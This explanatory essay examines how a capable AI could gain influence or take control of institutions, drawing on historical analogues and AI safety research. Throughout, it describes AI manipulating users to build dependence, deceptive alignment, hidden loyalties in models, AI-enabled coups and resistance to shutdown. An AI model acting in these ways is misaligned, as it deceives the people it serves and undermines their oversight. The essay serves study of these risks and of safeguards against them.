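# How a Highly Capable AI Could Gain Influence in Society, and What Historical Cases Can Tell Us

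## What it means for an AI to gain influence

An artificial intelligence (AI) has influence in a society when people, firms or governments make different decisions because of it. Researchers in AI safety study how far such influence could grow and whether people could take it back. Many of them look to historical cases in which people with superior knowledge or technology encountered an established power.

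A finance ministry has to produce a revenue forecast every autumn. In the first year, its forecasters run their own model, ask an AI system to check the result, and reject much of its answer. By the third year, the system's figure goes into the budget unless an official writes a memo explaining why it shouldn't. Few do, since the system has mostly been right. By the sixth year, the senior forecasters have retired, nobody has maintained the old model, and the tax authority and the central bank base their own work on the system's output. The minister can still cancel the contract, but the country would then have no budget by the legal deadline.

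Nobody in this story may have made a mistake, and each step may have improved the forecasts. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) stresses that AI advice can improve poor decisions and bring expertise to people who could not otherwise afford it. The paper therefore asks whether delegation is better or worse than the alternatives, and for whom. Still, the minister in year six is in a different position from the minister in year one, and it helps to have words for the difference.

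### Influence, control and takeover

*Influence* is the capacity to change what people or institutions decide, whether or not anyone intends it. The system has some influence from the first year, whenever a forecaster changes a number after reading its answer. *Control* is influence that others can no longer veto, withdraw or reverse. In the first year, the forecasters regularly veto the system's answers. In the sixth, the minister still has a formal veto, but whether influence has turned into control depends on whether she could actually hire new forecasters, buy a rival system or live with a bad budget for a year.

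Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe the same predicament in general terms in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* An organisation may keep its legal authority and physical access to a system but still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They emphasise whether delegation remains reversible in practice. Independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and rehearsed transitions all make it easier to reverse.

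A person can sign every decision and still have little control over the outcome. *The social consequences of AI delegation* points out that human control means little if the person's role shrinks to "a rapid endorsement of a machine-generated option". Sienicki and Sienicki add that reviewers need information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. In the ministry, the memo rule made it harder to refuse, and the retirements left reviewers without the competence they needed.

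*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) considers control from the side of the people who might lose it. It defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the ability to set and revise goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to cope with disturbances (called "requisite variety" in cybernetics), and parts whose goals fit those of the whole. The minister in year six can still set goals, such as how large a deficit to run, but her ministry now senses the economy through a single system.

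On this account, control comes in levels, so the ministry can lose control of forecasting while keeping control of tax policy. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. If the system broke down, the minister would lose the ability to pass a budget, and nobody else would gain it.

*Takeover* is a much more specific event in which an AI, or a group using one, gains control over a state or the world against the will of those who held it. The ministry story contains no takeover, because the people in charge agreed to every step. Some arguments that a takeover could happen rely on a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete domination. Researchers use the term *gradual disempowerment* for the slow loss of human influence through many small acts of delegation, which requires no such lead. Heavy reliance on AI is also not necessarily permanent.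 Sienicki and Sienicki reserve "permanent human disempowerment" for the case where humanity has lost both meaningful influence over its future and every realistic means of restoring it, which is a far stronger claim than that a ministry would struggle without its software.

### Influence sought and influence handed over

If training had instead left the system with an objective it could serve better the more the ministry relied on it, and the system slanted its answers to make the human forecasters look unreliable, the six years might have looked exactly the same to the minister.

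In this version, the AI seeks influence, meaning that it chooses actions because they increase its influence. This does not imply that it is conscious or has feelings. In the original version, people hand influence over because doing so saves them time or money. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) outlines both routes. In the first, AI assistants manipulate their users and feed them biased information, and users delegate increasingly important tasks to them until the assistants effectively control large organisations. In the second, companies and governments gradually cede control for the sake of efficiency and competitiveness.

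The difference affects what would help. A ministry that has drifted into dependence can train new forecasters without interference from the software. A system that seeks influence might well obstruct this, and would have reason to hide it. Evidence of growing reliance is therefore not enough to tell which of the two is happening.

When an AI seems to have gained influence over a government, some or all of that influence may belong to the AI's supplier rather than to the AI or the ministry. Language models carry preferences about what counts as a good outcome, and *The social consequences of AI delegation* traces these to training and to corporate design decisions that users did not choose. One anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, imagined people delegating more and more to the tools of the top two AI companies, which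 would give the owners of those companies de facto influence.

### Four outcomes and four questions

When new knowledge or technology arrives, somebody is usually already in charge. What happens next can take four forms:

- **Absorption**: an institution takes in the new knowledge or technology and stays in charge of its use.
- **Resistance**: an institution bans, delays or restricts it.
- **Exploitation**: a power holder or faction uses it to gain on its rivals.
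- **Displacement**: those who hold the new knowledge or technology end up with control in place of the earlier power holders.

The finance ministry could reach any of these outcomes. It could keep its own forecasters and use the system as one adviser among several. Parliament could forbid automated forecasts. The minister could use the system's better forecasts to win every argument with the spending departments, taking influence from them. Or ministers could change while the system, or the firm behind it, in effect writes the budget. One case can also pass through several outcomes. For example, a minister who exploits the system against her colleagues has a strong motive to let her own dependence on it grow.

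Four questions tell the outcomes apart, and they apply to a sixteenth-century court as readily as to a modern ministry.

| | Who decides? | Who can dismiss whom? | Who else can supply the knowledge? | Who commands force and revenue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | The institution, now better informed | The institution can dismiss the newcomer | Its own staff, or competing suppliers | The institution |
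| Resistance | The institution, without the newcomer | The institution keeps the newcomer out | Often rivals abroad, which makes a ban costly | The institution |
| Exploitation | One faction | The faction can dismiss the newcomer and, increasingly, its rivals | Few sources within the rivals' reach | Increasingly the faction |
| Displacement | The holders of the new knowledge | The holders can dismiss the old rulers | Nobody the old rulers can turn to | The holders |

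In real cases, the four questions seldom have matching answers, and the differences are informative. In year six the minister still formally makes the decisions, and she can dismiss the system, though doing so would be ruinous. The state still has its police and its tax collectors. But she has no good alternative supplier, and that was true for years before anyone noticed. Competing suppliers would help, though less than their number suggests if their systems resemble one another. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that systems sharing models or data can make correlated errors.

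The question about force and revenue guards against a different mistake, that of treating intelligence as if it were power. Sienicki and Sienicki write a system's effective power as

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

where c stands for its cognitive capabilities, a for its autonomy, r for its access to resources, d for the authority people have delegated to it, k for its coordination and coupling with other actors, and η for the surrounding institutions and controls. They specify neither a scale nor a form for F, so nobody can compute anything with it. It does make plain that an extremely capable system with no resources, authority or allies may have little power, while a mediocre one that sits inside a critical decision may have a lot.

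### What AI can do in late 2026

Ngo and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as AI that performs at or above human level on a wide range of cognitive tasks that matter in the real world, such as writing software or running a company. A "highly capable AI" can fall somewhat short of that, but it can do enough of the work institutions depend on, and do it well enough, that people have reason to follow its advice or let it act. The most capable systems now work as *agents*, which plan, use software tools and complete many steps without a person approving each one. More than a billion people use AI in some form.

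METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in hours of human expert work, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, such as half the time. The latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

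AI laboratories have gone furthest in handing work over to AI. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive gave that figure in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. Engineers still approve the code. At Anthropic the share is 80%, and human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By September, Anthropic was saying that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). A firm that produces code faster than its staff can read it has the same problem as the ministry in its third year.

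These abilities are uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The writer Ramez Naam doubts that benchmark time horizons describe ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that, at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A gap this large is a reason for caution when using benchmark results to predict how well an AI would perform in a government ministry. It matters less for influence than for competence, because officials follow a system when they think it is better than the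 alternative, or merely quicker, and they can be wrong.

### Why people turn to history

No government has yet lived with an AI of this kind for decades, so there is no record of how cases like the ministry's usually end. The closest substitute is a *historical analogue*, a past case used to infer something about AI because the two share features. Ngo and colleagues reason this way when they support the worry about AI-designed weapons by observing that technological innovations have often given some groups overwhelming advantages.

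To judge how much weight such an inference can carry, *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) draws on the philosopher Mary Hesse, who distinguished the features two cases share (the positive analogy) from those they do not (the negative analogy). Hesse also separated the similarities between two cases from the causal links within each one. In 1785, for example, Thomas Reid made a case for life on Mars from the properties it shares with Earth. The planets did share those properties, but it was an open question whether they had anything to do with what makes a planet habitable.

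Comparing an AI with a royal adviser can be misleading. Both supply knowledge that the ruler cannot easily check, but advisers may have stayed loyal because they were mortal, few in number and in need of protection. If so, their loyalty is poor evidence that an AI would be loyal, since software can run in many copies at once and has no family at court to protect.

A historical case can be useful even if it differs from AI in important ways. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that much of the comparison's value does not depend on close similarity, because it supplies concepts, warns of policies that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a reply to critics who object that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across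 the economy. One work in the review, by Toby Ord, recounts how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, despite the project's extreme security. Ord concludes that a leading AI project should expect rivals close behind it. This evidence about who else can supply the knowledge holds up fairly well despite the differences between a bomb and a computer program, because it concerns how hard people find it to keep ideas secret.

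Historical cases can show that something happened at least once, and the steps involved. They are poor guides to how often it happens, because people remember and write about the dramatic cases (a form of selection bias). Statistics on *diffusion*, the spread of a technology from first use to wide use, cover many technologies and give typical speeds, but they do not show who ended up in charge.

Theoretical arguments and thought experiments are useful even without data. A theoretical argument shows what follows if an AI has certain goals and abilities, but not whether any AI has them. A thought experiment can isolate one factor, such as great knowledge in someone with no money or friends, but its result is only as good as the judgement of the person imagining it.

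Controlled experiments come closest to measuring influence directly. A researcher could give the AI's forecast to half the ministry's officials, chosen at random, and count how many change their own figure. But the dependence took six years to form, and an experiment that long would be hard to run. For changes this slow, the best evidence comes from observing deployed systems, and the companies hold most of the records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

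## Arguments about an AI that seeks influence for itself

Some people worry that somebody might accidentally build a forecasting system that slants its answers to keep a finance ministry dependent on it, even though few would do so deliberately. This worry starts from the claim that an AI can usually get further towards its goal, whatever that goal is, if it has more influence. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, summarizes the argument as follows. People will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, but won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. The systems will be highly competent, so they will gain the power to achieve their goals. AI will therefore mostly control the future and steer it away from what people value.

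*The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* also gives reasons why nobody would prevent this. If an AI that could disempower humanity can be built, somebody will build it because of incentives and coordination problems. Giving an AI the goals its designers intended appears to be technically hard, and with many developers trying, some will get it wrong.

An argument like this becomes less certain with each premise it needs. If each of the three premises from AI Impacts had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, together they would give the conclusion about a 51% chance. Much of the dispute is about whether an AI's goals would favour seeking power, and whether its competence would bring it power.

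### Why so many goals favour power

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. It can't do so after somebody switches it off, so even this modest goal gives it a reason to stay on until the coffee arrives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the general point in 2012 with his *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some subgoals help with almost any final goal. Ngo and colleagues list several: acquiring money and tools, getting others to do what one wants, and stopping anyone from changing one's goals. The robot needs to stay on for only a few minutes, but the larger concern is with goals that cover long periods and large scales. These could emerge if developers train AI directly on work such as scientific research or running a big organisation.

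Alexander Turner and his co-authors proved a formal version of the thesis in 2021. They defined the power of a state as its average value across a wide range of reward functions, which are rules for scoring outcomes. They showed that, in many environments, the best policy for a randomly chosen reward function tends to move towards high-power states. Suppose going left leads to one outcome and going right leads to a choice of three. If an agent is equally likely to prefer any of the four, going right is its best move three times out of four.

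Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, though. Oberman (2026) notes in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* that the philosophers David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney attribute the theorem's generality to its assumption about how goals are distributed. If developers reliably train an agent to prefer the outcome on the left, it doesn't matter that there are three outcomes on the right. The theorem shows that power is useful for many goals, but it doesn't show which goals training produces.

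Training could also hide the problem from the people best placed to fix it. Ngo and colleagues describe an AI that has acquired an unintended long-term goal and knows that it is in training. It has reason to behave well, because people will then trust and deploy it, and training will be less likely to alter its goal. Behaving well for these reasons is called *deceptive alignment*, and the rewards the AI earns by doing so would reinforce that goal. Punishing power-seeking whenever people notice it may not help, because the AI could learn to seek power only where nobody is looking. In an experiment that Ngo and colleagues cite, researchers built models that behaved well in training and badly once the date changed. In the largest models, this behaviour often survived safety training. Because the researchers created the behaviour on purpose, the result is evidence that it can last, but much weaker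 evidence that it would arise unaided.

Even an AI that would benefit from more power might have no reason to attempt a takeover. Katja Grace makes this point in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She would like some good romance, and controlling the universe would presumably help, but trying to get control of it would be an absurdly expensive way to find a partner. A simple expected-value calculation makes the trade-off explicit. An AI that cares only about results would attempt a takeover if

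p·S + (1 − p)·F > B

where p is its chance of success, S is how well success would serve its goal, F is how well failure would serve it, and B is the value of the best peaceful alternative. Suppose that failure is worth 0, because its developers would shut it down, and that peaceful work is worth 90. If a successful takeover is worth 100, the AI needs a better than 90% chance. If it is worth 1,000, a 9% chance is enough. Takeover therefore appeals mainly to an AI that is nearly certain to win or whose goal has almost no upper limit. Smaller steps, such as avoiding a shutdown or slanting a forecast, cost much less and put less at risk, so the argument about goals supports the expectation of influence-seeking better than it supports the expectation of takeover.

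### How large an advantage would be enough

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a hostile AI would stop cooperating once it had a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough for complete domination. An AI that expects to reach that point has little reason to reveal its hostility earlier. How much capability it would need depends on how capable its rivals are. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

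*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) argued that an AI doesn't have to outdo people at everything. It needs only the abilities that its plan requires, such as social manipulation or cyberwarfare, which Sotala calls *crucial capabilities*. How good it must be at them depends on the defences it faces. Sotala also defined a *major strategic advantage* as enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, meaning ten million or more deaths, but not enough to rule it. An AI might also act long before it was ready. If two AI systems could each win given enough time, each risks the other moving first, so acting early with a slim chance of success may look better than waiting until the chance is even smaller. Some AIs might not aim at takeover, and want only enough autonomy to protect themselves from stronger systems.

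A story in which one AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and conquers the world can fail at many points. But if several different stories lead to disaster, the chance that at least one comes true is higher than the chance of any one of them.

Both works predate today's chatbots, and parts of them are dated. Companies have sold access to their AIs as widely as they can, whereas writers of that period often pictured a laboratory struggling to keep an AI locked in. Sotala did consider that people might release an AI or give it a corporation to run, and put economic benefit and competitive pressure first among the reasons. The idea of crucial capabilities has also held up, because current models are far better at some tasks than at others.

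### Advice, persuasion, money and invention

An AI may gain influence without anyone releasing it. Sotala describes one that is officially only an adviser to a corporation but has never been wrong, so no manager will risk their job by going against it. In Sotala's example, Google follows the recommendations of a strategy AI, grows more powerful, and takes increasingly questionable steps that the AI has nudged it towards. In Ngo and colleagues' sketch of delegated decision-making, AI assistants gain influence in a similar way, and people eventually give them tasks that include designing more advanced AI, which could let an assistant affect the goals of its successors.

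*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people are wrong to picture AI persuasion as a salesman's pitch. In its hypothetical example, a busy politician's AI claims that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. The chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences, a think tank report shows that the adviser's foreign policy advice has been poor, and angry emails arrive about an issue the adviser said to ignore. When the politician asks for evidence against the claim, the AI supplies the weakest it can find. The politician once dismissed the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, which led to $40 million of emergency repairs. It has been sensible to believe the AI nearly every time, and nothing about this claim looks different.

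The essay answers three objections. The first is that governments will adopt AI too slowly for this to matter. The essay argues that they are already adopting it, and cites the Pentagon's plan, announced in January 2026, to put leading models on all its networks. The second is that people are stubborn. The essay argues that they tend to believe sources that have been useful to them, and that a flexible AI can frame most requests to suit a person's existing beliefs. The third is that somebody harmed by the lie will speak up. The essay accepts that they might, but argues that the AI may decide which messages the politician reads, and that people have often kept false beliefs when others tried to correct them.

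The deception in this scene works because the report, the emails and the chief of staff's impression all come partly from the same AI. A politician with one independent source would be much harder to fool. The essay accepts that a rival AI could be that source, but doubts that it would always be able to notice the lie or have a reason to report it. The essay also deliberately assumes a bad case, in which AI systems lie, may collude, and face no special safeguards.

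Earning money is a less promising way for an AI to gain influence than it sounds. An AI could do very valuable work and own nothing because, as Grace observes, the wages would normally go to its owners. The owners don't need to pay the AI to motivate it. But it could shape the work it does, for example by writing an advertisement that satisfies the client and also slightly furthers its own ends. An AI that runs a company is in a stronger position, since it can spend the company's money without owning it.

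New technology could make the cooperation of owners and politicians unnecessary. In the second sketch by Ngo and colleagues, AI systems design weapons more powerful than any that people control, gain access to factories, and use the weapons to attack or extort. They cite an AI for drug development that researchers repurposed to design toxins as an early sign of the ability to design weapons. This route most resembles older takeover stories, in which a few AI systems quickly invent something decisive. Ngo and colleagues report that many alignment researchers worry more about the gradual route, in which millions or billions of copies spread through society as assistants and decision-makers. The weapons route demands much more, because a design is useless without materials, machinery and people or robots to operate it.

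### An adviser that can only talk

The finance ministry might try to stay safe by letting its AI only answer questions, with no access to accounts or machines. AI safety researchers call this *boxing*. The AI can then affect the world only through the person who reads its answers, and that person is free to ignore them. Oberman shows mathematically how this protection can gradually weaken.

Oberman gives the example of driving directions. A driver checks an assistant's first few routes, finds them good, and stops checking. A year later the driver follows every turn and couldn't find the way alone. The driver still has the same goals but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

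The model divides such a relationship into rounds. In each round t, the person's task is in some state xₜ and the adviser sends a message mₜ. The key variable is εₜ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. The next state is drawn from a mixture:

xₜ₊₁ ~ (1 − εₜ)·T₀(xₜ) + εₜ·D(xₜ, mₜ)

T₀ gives the probabilities of what happens when people do what they would have done anyway, and D gives them for when they do as the message directs. So at ε = 0 the adviser has no influence, and at ε = 1 it is in effect acting through the person's hands. Reliance then changes according to

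εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)·εₜ + η(mₜ)·(1 − εₜ)

Here η(mₜ) measures how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is the rate at which reliance fades. Flattering or dependence-building messages have a high η. The factor (1 − εₜ) slows the growth of reliance as it approaches its maximum.

An AI adviser can have a reason to build reliance even if it has no ambition. Oberman supposes that the adviser earns a reward equal to the user's approval, and that users who already defer to it question its answers less and rate them higher. Each round, it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that cultivates dependence. In the worked example, cultivating dependence immediately lowers approval by 0.1 points. It also raises reliance from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 points in every later round, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. In a conversation of 15 rounds, a cultivating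 message at the start gains about 0.097 points in later rounds, less than the 0.1 points lost. In a conversation of 16 rounds, it gains about 0.102 points, so the one extra round changes the best policy from never cultivating dependence to cultivating it.

Under the same formulas, with no time limit and no fading, the adviser cultivates for 64 rounds, until the user follows its advice about 47% of the time. If each round counts only 1% less than the one before, the adviser continues until the user follows its advice about 90% of the time.

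A safety check at launch would miss all of this. On the first day the user ignores the adviser, so ε, the share of behaviour that follows the advice, is 0 and no message can do much harm. Even if the check also barred any message from shifting the probabilities of what happens next by more than the current ε, every message would pass while ε kept rising, because a message can act only through that share of behaviour. Looking for harmful recommendations wouldn't solve the problem either, since a message can deepen reliance while recommending exactly what the user was going to do.

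Two safeguards work better in the model. One is a limit on ε that the conversation cannot change, which bounds how much control the person can lose from then on. The other is wiping the adviser's memory often enough to remove its reason to cultivate. Neither reverses the effects of advice the person has already followed, and both make the adviser somewhat less helpful.

In this model, even a kind adviser reduces the user's control. The user loses nothing as long as the adviser recommends only what the user would have chosen, but at high ε the user could not resist if the advice changed.

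The model avoids the objection to Turner's theorem because it assumes one ordinary reward, approval, instead of a random draw over all possible goals. But it also assumes that reliance depends on how the adviser cultivates it and not on whether the advice is good, whereas a real driver who was given bad directions would probably start checking again. It leaves out people who use the advice to make a plan of their own, such as a driver who infers from the suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a third road. In the other direction, it ignores the loss of skill through disuse, which would make dependence harder to reverse. Real users should not be expected to change at the sixteenth message, but the model shows that the length of a relationship can determine whether a system is safe, even if the system itself stays the same.

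### Dictators and human proxies

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* offers a blunter argument that an AI could gain control of a state through persuasion. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon Bonaparte each did it with merely human abilities. An AI could therefore pick a human proxy and help that person to power, or, more realistically, back a whole portfolio of proxies and give more help to those who make progress. A twentieth-century dictator could order his subjects to build weapons and industry, which would be enough for an AI that planned to manage without people later. (A leader who uses AI to stage his own coup is a different case, because he gains the control himself.)

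The essay grew out of a debate with a friend who argued that there is mostly an "efficient market for power". In an efficient financial market, traders have already taken the easy profits. Likewise, if there were an easy way to gain power, ambitious people would already be using it and others would be guarding against it. An attacker can break into a computer within a minute, but people in a society notice strange events, grow suspicious and organise against whoever is behind them.

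The essay replies that this market has repeatedly failed in times of crisis. Revolutions are common, and some dictators held power until they died. Its examples are mixed on this point, since coalitions of other states brought down both Bonaparte and Hitler, but only after years of war and millions of deaths. These cases give little reason to expect a quick correction, though they do suggest that control over one state falls well short of control over the world.

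These men may simply have been lucky, since Lenin failed for years before a world war created his opening. The essay answers that an AI could also wait for an opening or help to create one, and that a more intelligent plotter needs less luck. It adds that Lenin and Hitler both wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. Such open ambition is rare in the general population but common among dictators, which the essay takes as evidence that skill and effort mattered.

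This is a clear case of selection bias. The evidence shows how many dictators were ambitious, but the portfolio idea depends on how many ambitious people become dictators, and nobody has a good estimate of that. If each proxy had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 proxies would give a 63% chance of at least one success. If each had a 0.01% chance, 100 proxies would give about a 1% chance. The attempts would not be independent either, because proxies in one country would compete for the same office, and police who exposed one would start looking for the rest.

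A successful proxy may also stop cooperating. In 1917 the German government let Lenin travel home across Germany in the hope that he would take Russia out of the war. He did, but Germany never controlled him. An AI would need its proxy to remain dependent on it even after the proxy had gained an army and a secret police, when the proxy would need the AI least.

Finding people willing to help an AI looks easier. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points to users so absorbed in conversations with chatbots that they damage their own lives, and to the heads of AI companies, who tend to expect good things of their own products and whose systems write code that runs almost everywhere. But people in a chatbot-fuelled crisis may be poorly suited to building a movement. One commenter on the essay suspects that the young professionals who would be most useful to an AI are unusually resistant to becoming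 attached to one. Another expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics long before it became superhuman at persuasion, because evolution has heavily optimised people for persuading one another. *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) describes experiments that count against this expectation for written arguments, where AI already outperformed expert humans. But building a movement takes more than written arguments. And if everyone has access to a persuasive AI, more people can compete for power, and each may find it harder to win.

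### Whether greater intelligence brings power

All of these routes assume that a large enough advantage in intelligence will eventually overcome disadvantages in money, allies and legal standing. Grace knows of no good reason to believe this. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice struggles all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes mostly from knowledge accumulated over many generations and from living among people who coordinate well, and very little of it comes from his own intelligence.

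If that is right, an AI somewhat more intelligent than any human should not be able to outdo human society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the century's great mathematicians. Grace also doubts that intelligence brings people much power. Someone with an IQ of 130 earns perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and Mensa, the high-IQ society, is not a major force in the world. In some fields there may be little *headroom*, or room to improve on human performance. An AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, and a brilliant AI prosecutor might face a brilliant AI defence lawyer.

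Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that existing work already answers her objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, another point-by-point reply, starts from the view that AI would probably be superior enough to overpower humanity. The comparison with Alice is less reassuring than it first appears, because an AI that has learned from much of what people have written starts out closer to Bob. Grace herself guesses that AI will be better than people at absorbing knowledge and at coordinating. One AI also doesn't have to match a hundred thousand engineers if a hundred thousand copies can work together.

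For this reason Grace treats the total amount of AI work as an open empirical question. In 2022 she could imagine AI doing only a small fraction of the world's thinking for decades, while people gained experience in dealing with it. That period is already over at the leading AI companies, judging by how much of their code AI now writes. Her point about ownership holds up better, because the work still belongs to the companies and most of it goes to the tasks they assign.

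Some defenders of the argument reply that even if slightly superhuman AI stays within the system, a sufficiently capable AI will one day be able to overpower everyone. That would follow if nobody else's capabilities improved, but people who face a more capable AI in 2030 will have better tools than people have today, including other AI systems, provided those systems don't side with it. The danger depends on how far the AI is ahead of everyone else, so a slow and widely shared advance is less dangerous than a sudden one in a single laboratory. Small groups such as the conquistadors have occasionally defeated large states, but they too had to beat the particular opponents they faced at the time.

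Grace finally applies the argument to corporations. They pursue goals, they can do things no individual can, and their goals don't match those of humanity, yet few people expect them to exterminate anyone. One explanation is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse an order, resign or call a journalist. Grace replies that this difference must then be an explicit premise of the argument about AI. The difference would shrink in a company that replaced most of its staff with copies of one AI, since a plan that harmed the public would need far fewer people to cooperate.

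## Arguments about influence gained through human leaders and institutions

An AI workforce that never refused an order would also give more power to whoever runs a company, ministry or army. This can be dangerous even if the AI has no ambitions of its own. Some researchers therefore worry that a few people could use AI to seize a state. Others think most people could lose their influence without anyone seizing power, because firms and governments would no longer need them.

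### Coups that need very few people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, develops the first worry. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. Armies still rely on human soldiers, so parts of the argument concern a future that may be some way off.

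Coups normally need a lot of cooperation, even when few people take part. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. They succeeded because the rest of the army didn't stop them. A leader who is already in office also needs people to follow orders. In 1973, two senior American justice officials left their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. A third dismissed the prosecutor, so refusals don't always stop a leader, but these caused a public outcry.

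An army of robots might never refuse an order. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country in a tense standoff with a rival hurries to buy military robots. Their developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority, and in some situations the robots follow illegal orders. This could happen without anyone involved in the purchase planning a coup. A better rule is hard to write because the president and the courts may disagree about what is legal in a constitutional crisis, and commanders may not want a weapon that decides for itself who is right. If AI also does the work of civil servants and factory workers, a general strike loses most of its power. After the coup, the new ruler could replace the allies who helped, which dictators have rarely been able to do safely.

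AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has replaced its engineers with obedient AI. The executive orders it to make the next model secretly loyal to the executive, that model does the same to its successor, and eventually one of them designs the army's robots. Unlike an ordinary plotter, the executive doesn't have to recruit officers who might report the plot. The army might test its robots carefully and still miss the hidden loyalty, especially if only the company that built them has enough expertise to check them. Forethought accepted that secretly giving a prominent model such a loyalty would have been very hard in 2025, because it would have taken a lot of technical work. That protection weakens as AI does more of the work at AI companies.

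The third danger is that a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI, which could happen without anyone giving AI a role in government. They could use it to hack the army's systems, or to design weapons and build them in automated factories with no workers to raise the alarm. A lead of a few months might be enough. Forethought cites an estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page, came out three years before ChatGPT. Executives could also keep the best models from their own staff once they no longer needed human researchers.

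The evidence on whether access will become this concentrated is mixed. Forethought expects rising costs, faster AI research and government takeovers of AI projects to reduce the number of leading developers. But it also reports that more than twenty groups have trained models near the frontier since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before, and that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI led the field in April 2025 and still have the strongest public models in late 2026, so no single company has a clear lead in public models, though it is harder to tell what each one has in-house.

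Most of the safeguards Forethought proposes would deliberately restore the need for many people to agree. An army would buy AI from several suppliers, several people would have to approve any large operation, and outside auditors would look for hidden loyalties. A determined leader could remove some of these protections, but doing so would be a visible warning. The plotters would also risk winning the coup and then losing power to their own AI if it had only pretended to be loyal, as some rulers have lost power to their human servants.

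### The Chilean coup of 1973

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses Chile's military coup as a precedent for a sudden takeover by an AI, rather than by people using one. On 11 September 1973, the military overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. Six months earlier, his coalition had raised its share of the vote to 44%, from 36% in 1970, but this gave him no way to keep the military on his side. The dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years and reportedly tortured tens of thousands of people and killed thousands. Chin concludes that a powerful group with different aims can plan in secret, take control quickly and be very hard to remove.

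Chin acknowledges that humans carried out the whole coup, and suggests that a capable AI might one day orchestrate something similar remotely. But the Chilean generals already had the weapons, the bases and the authority to give orders. The case therefore shows how quickly a government can fall to those who command its forces, but doesn't explain how an AI would come to command them. It better matches Forethought's robot army, where the government itself supplies the weapons. Even there it fits badly in one way, because the generals needed soldiers to obey them, and AI might remove that need.

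### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. A government that needs skilled workers, taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep its population educated and reasonably content, whether or not it cares about them. Every society so far has had this need, so its effects are easy to overlook.

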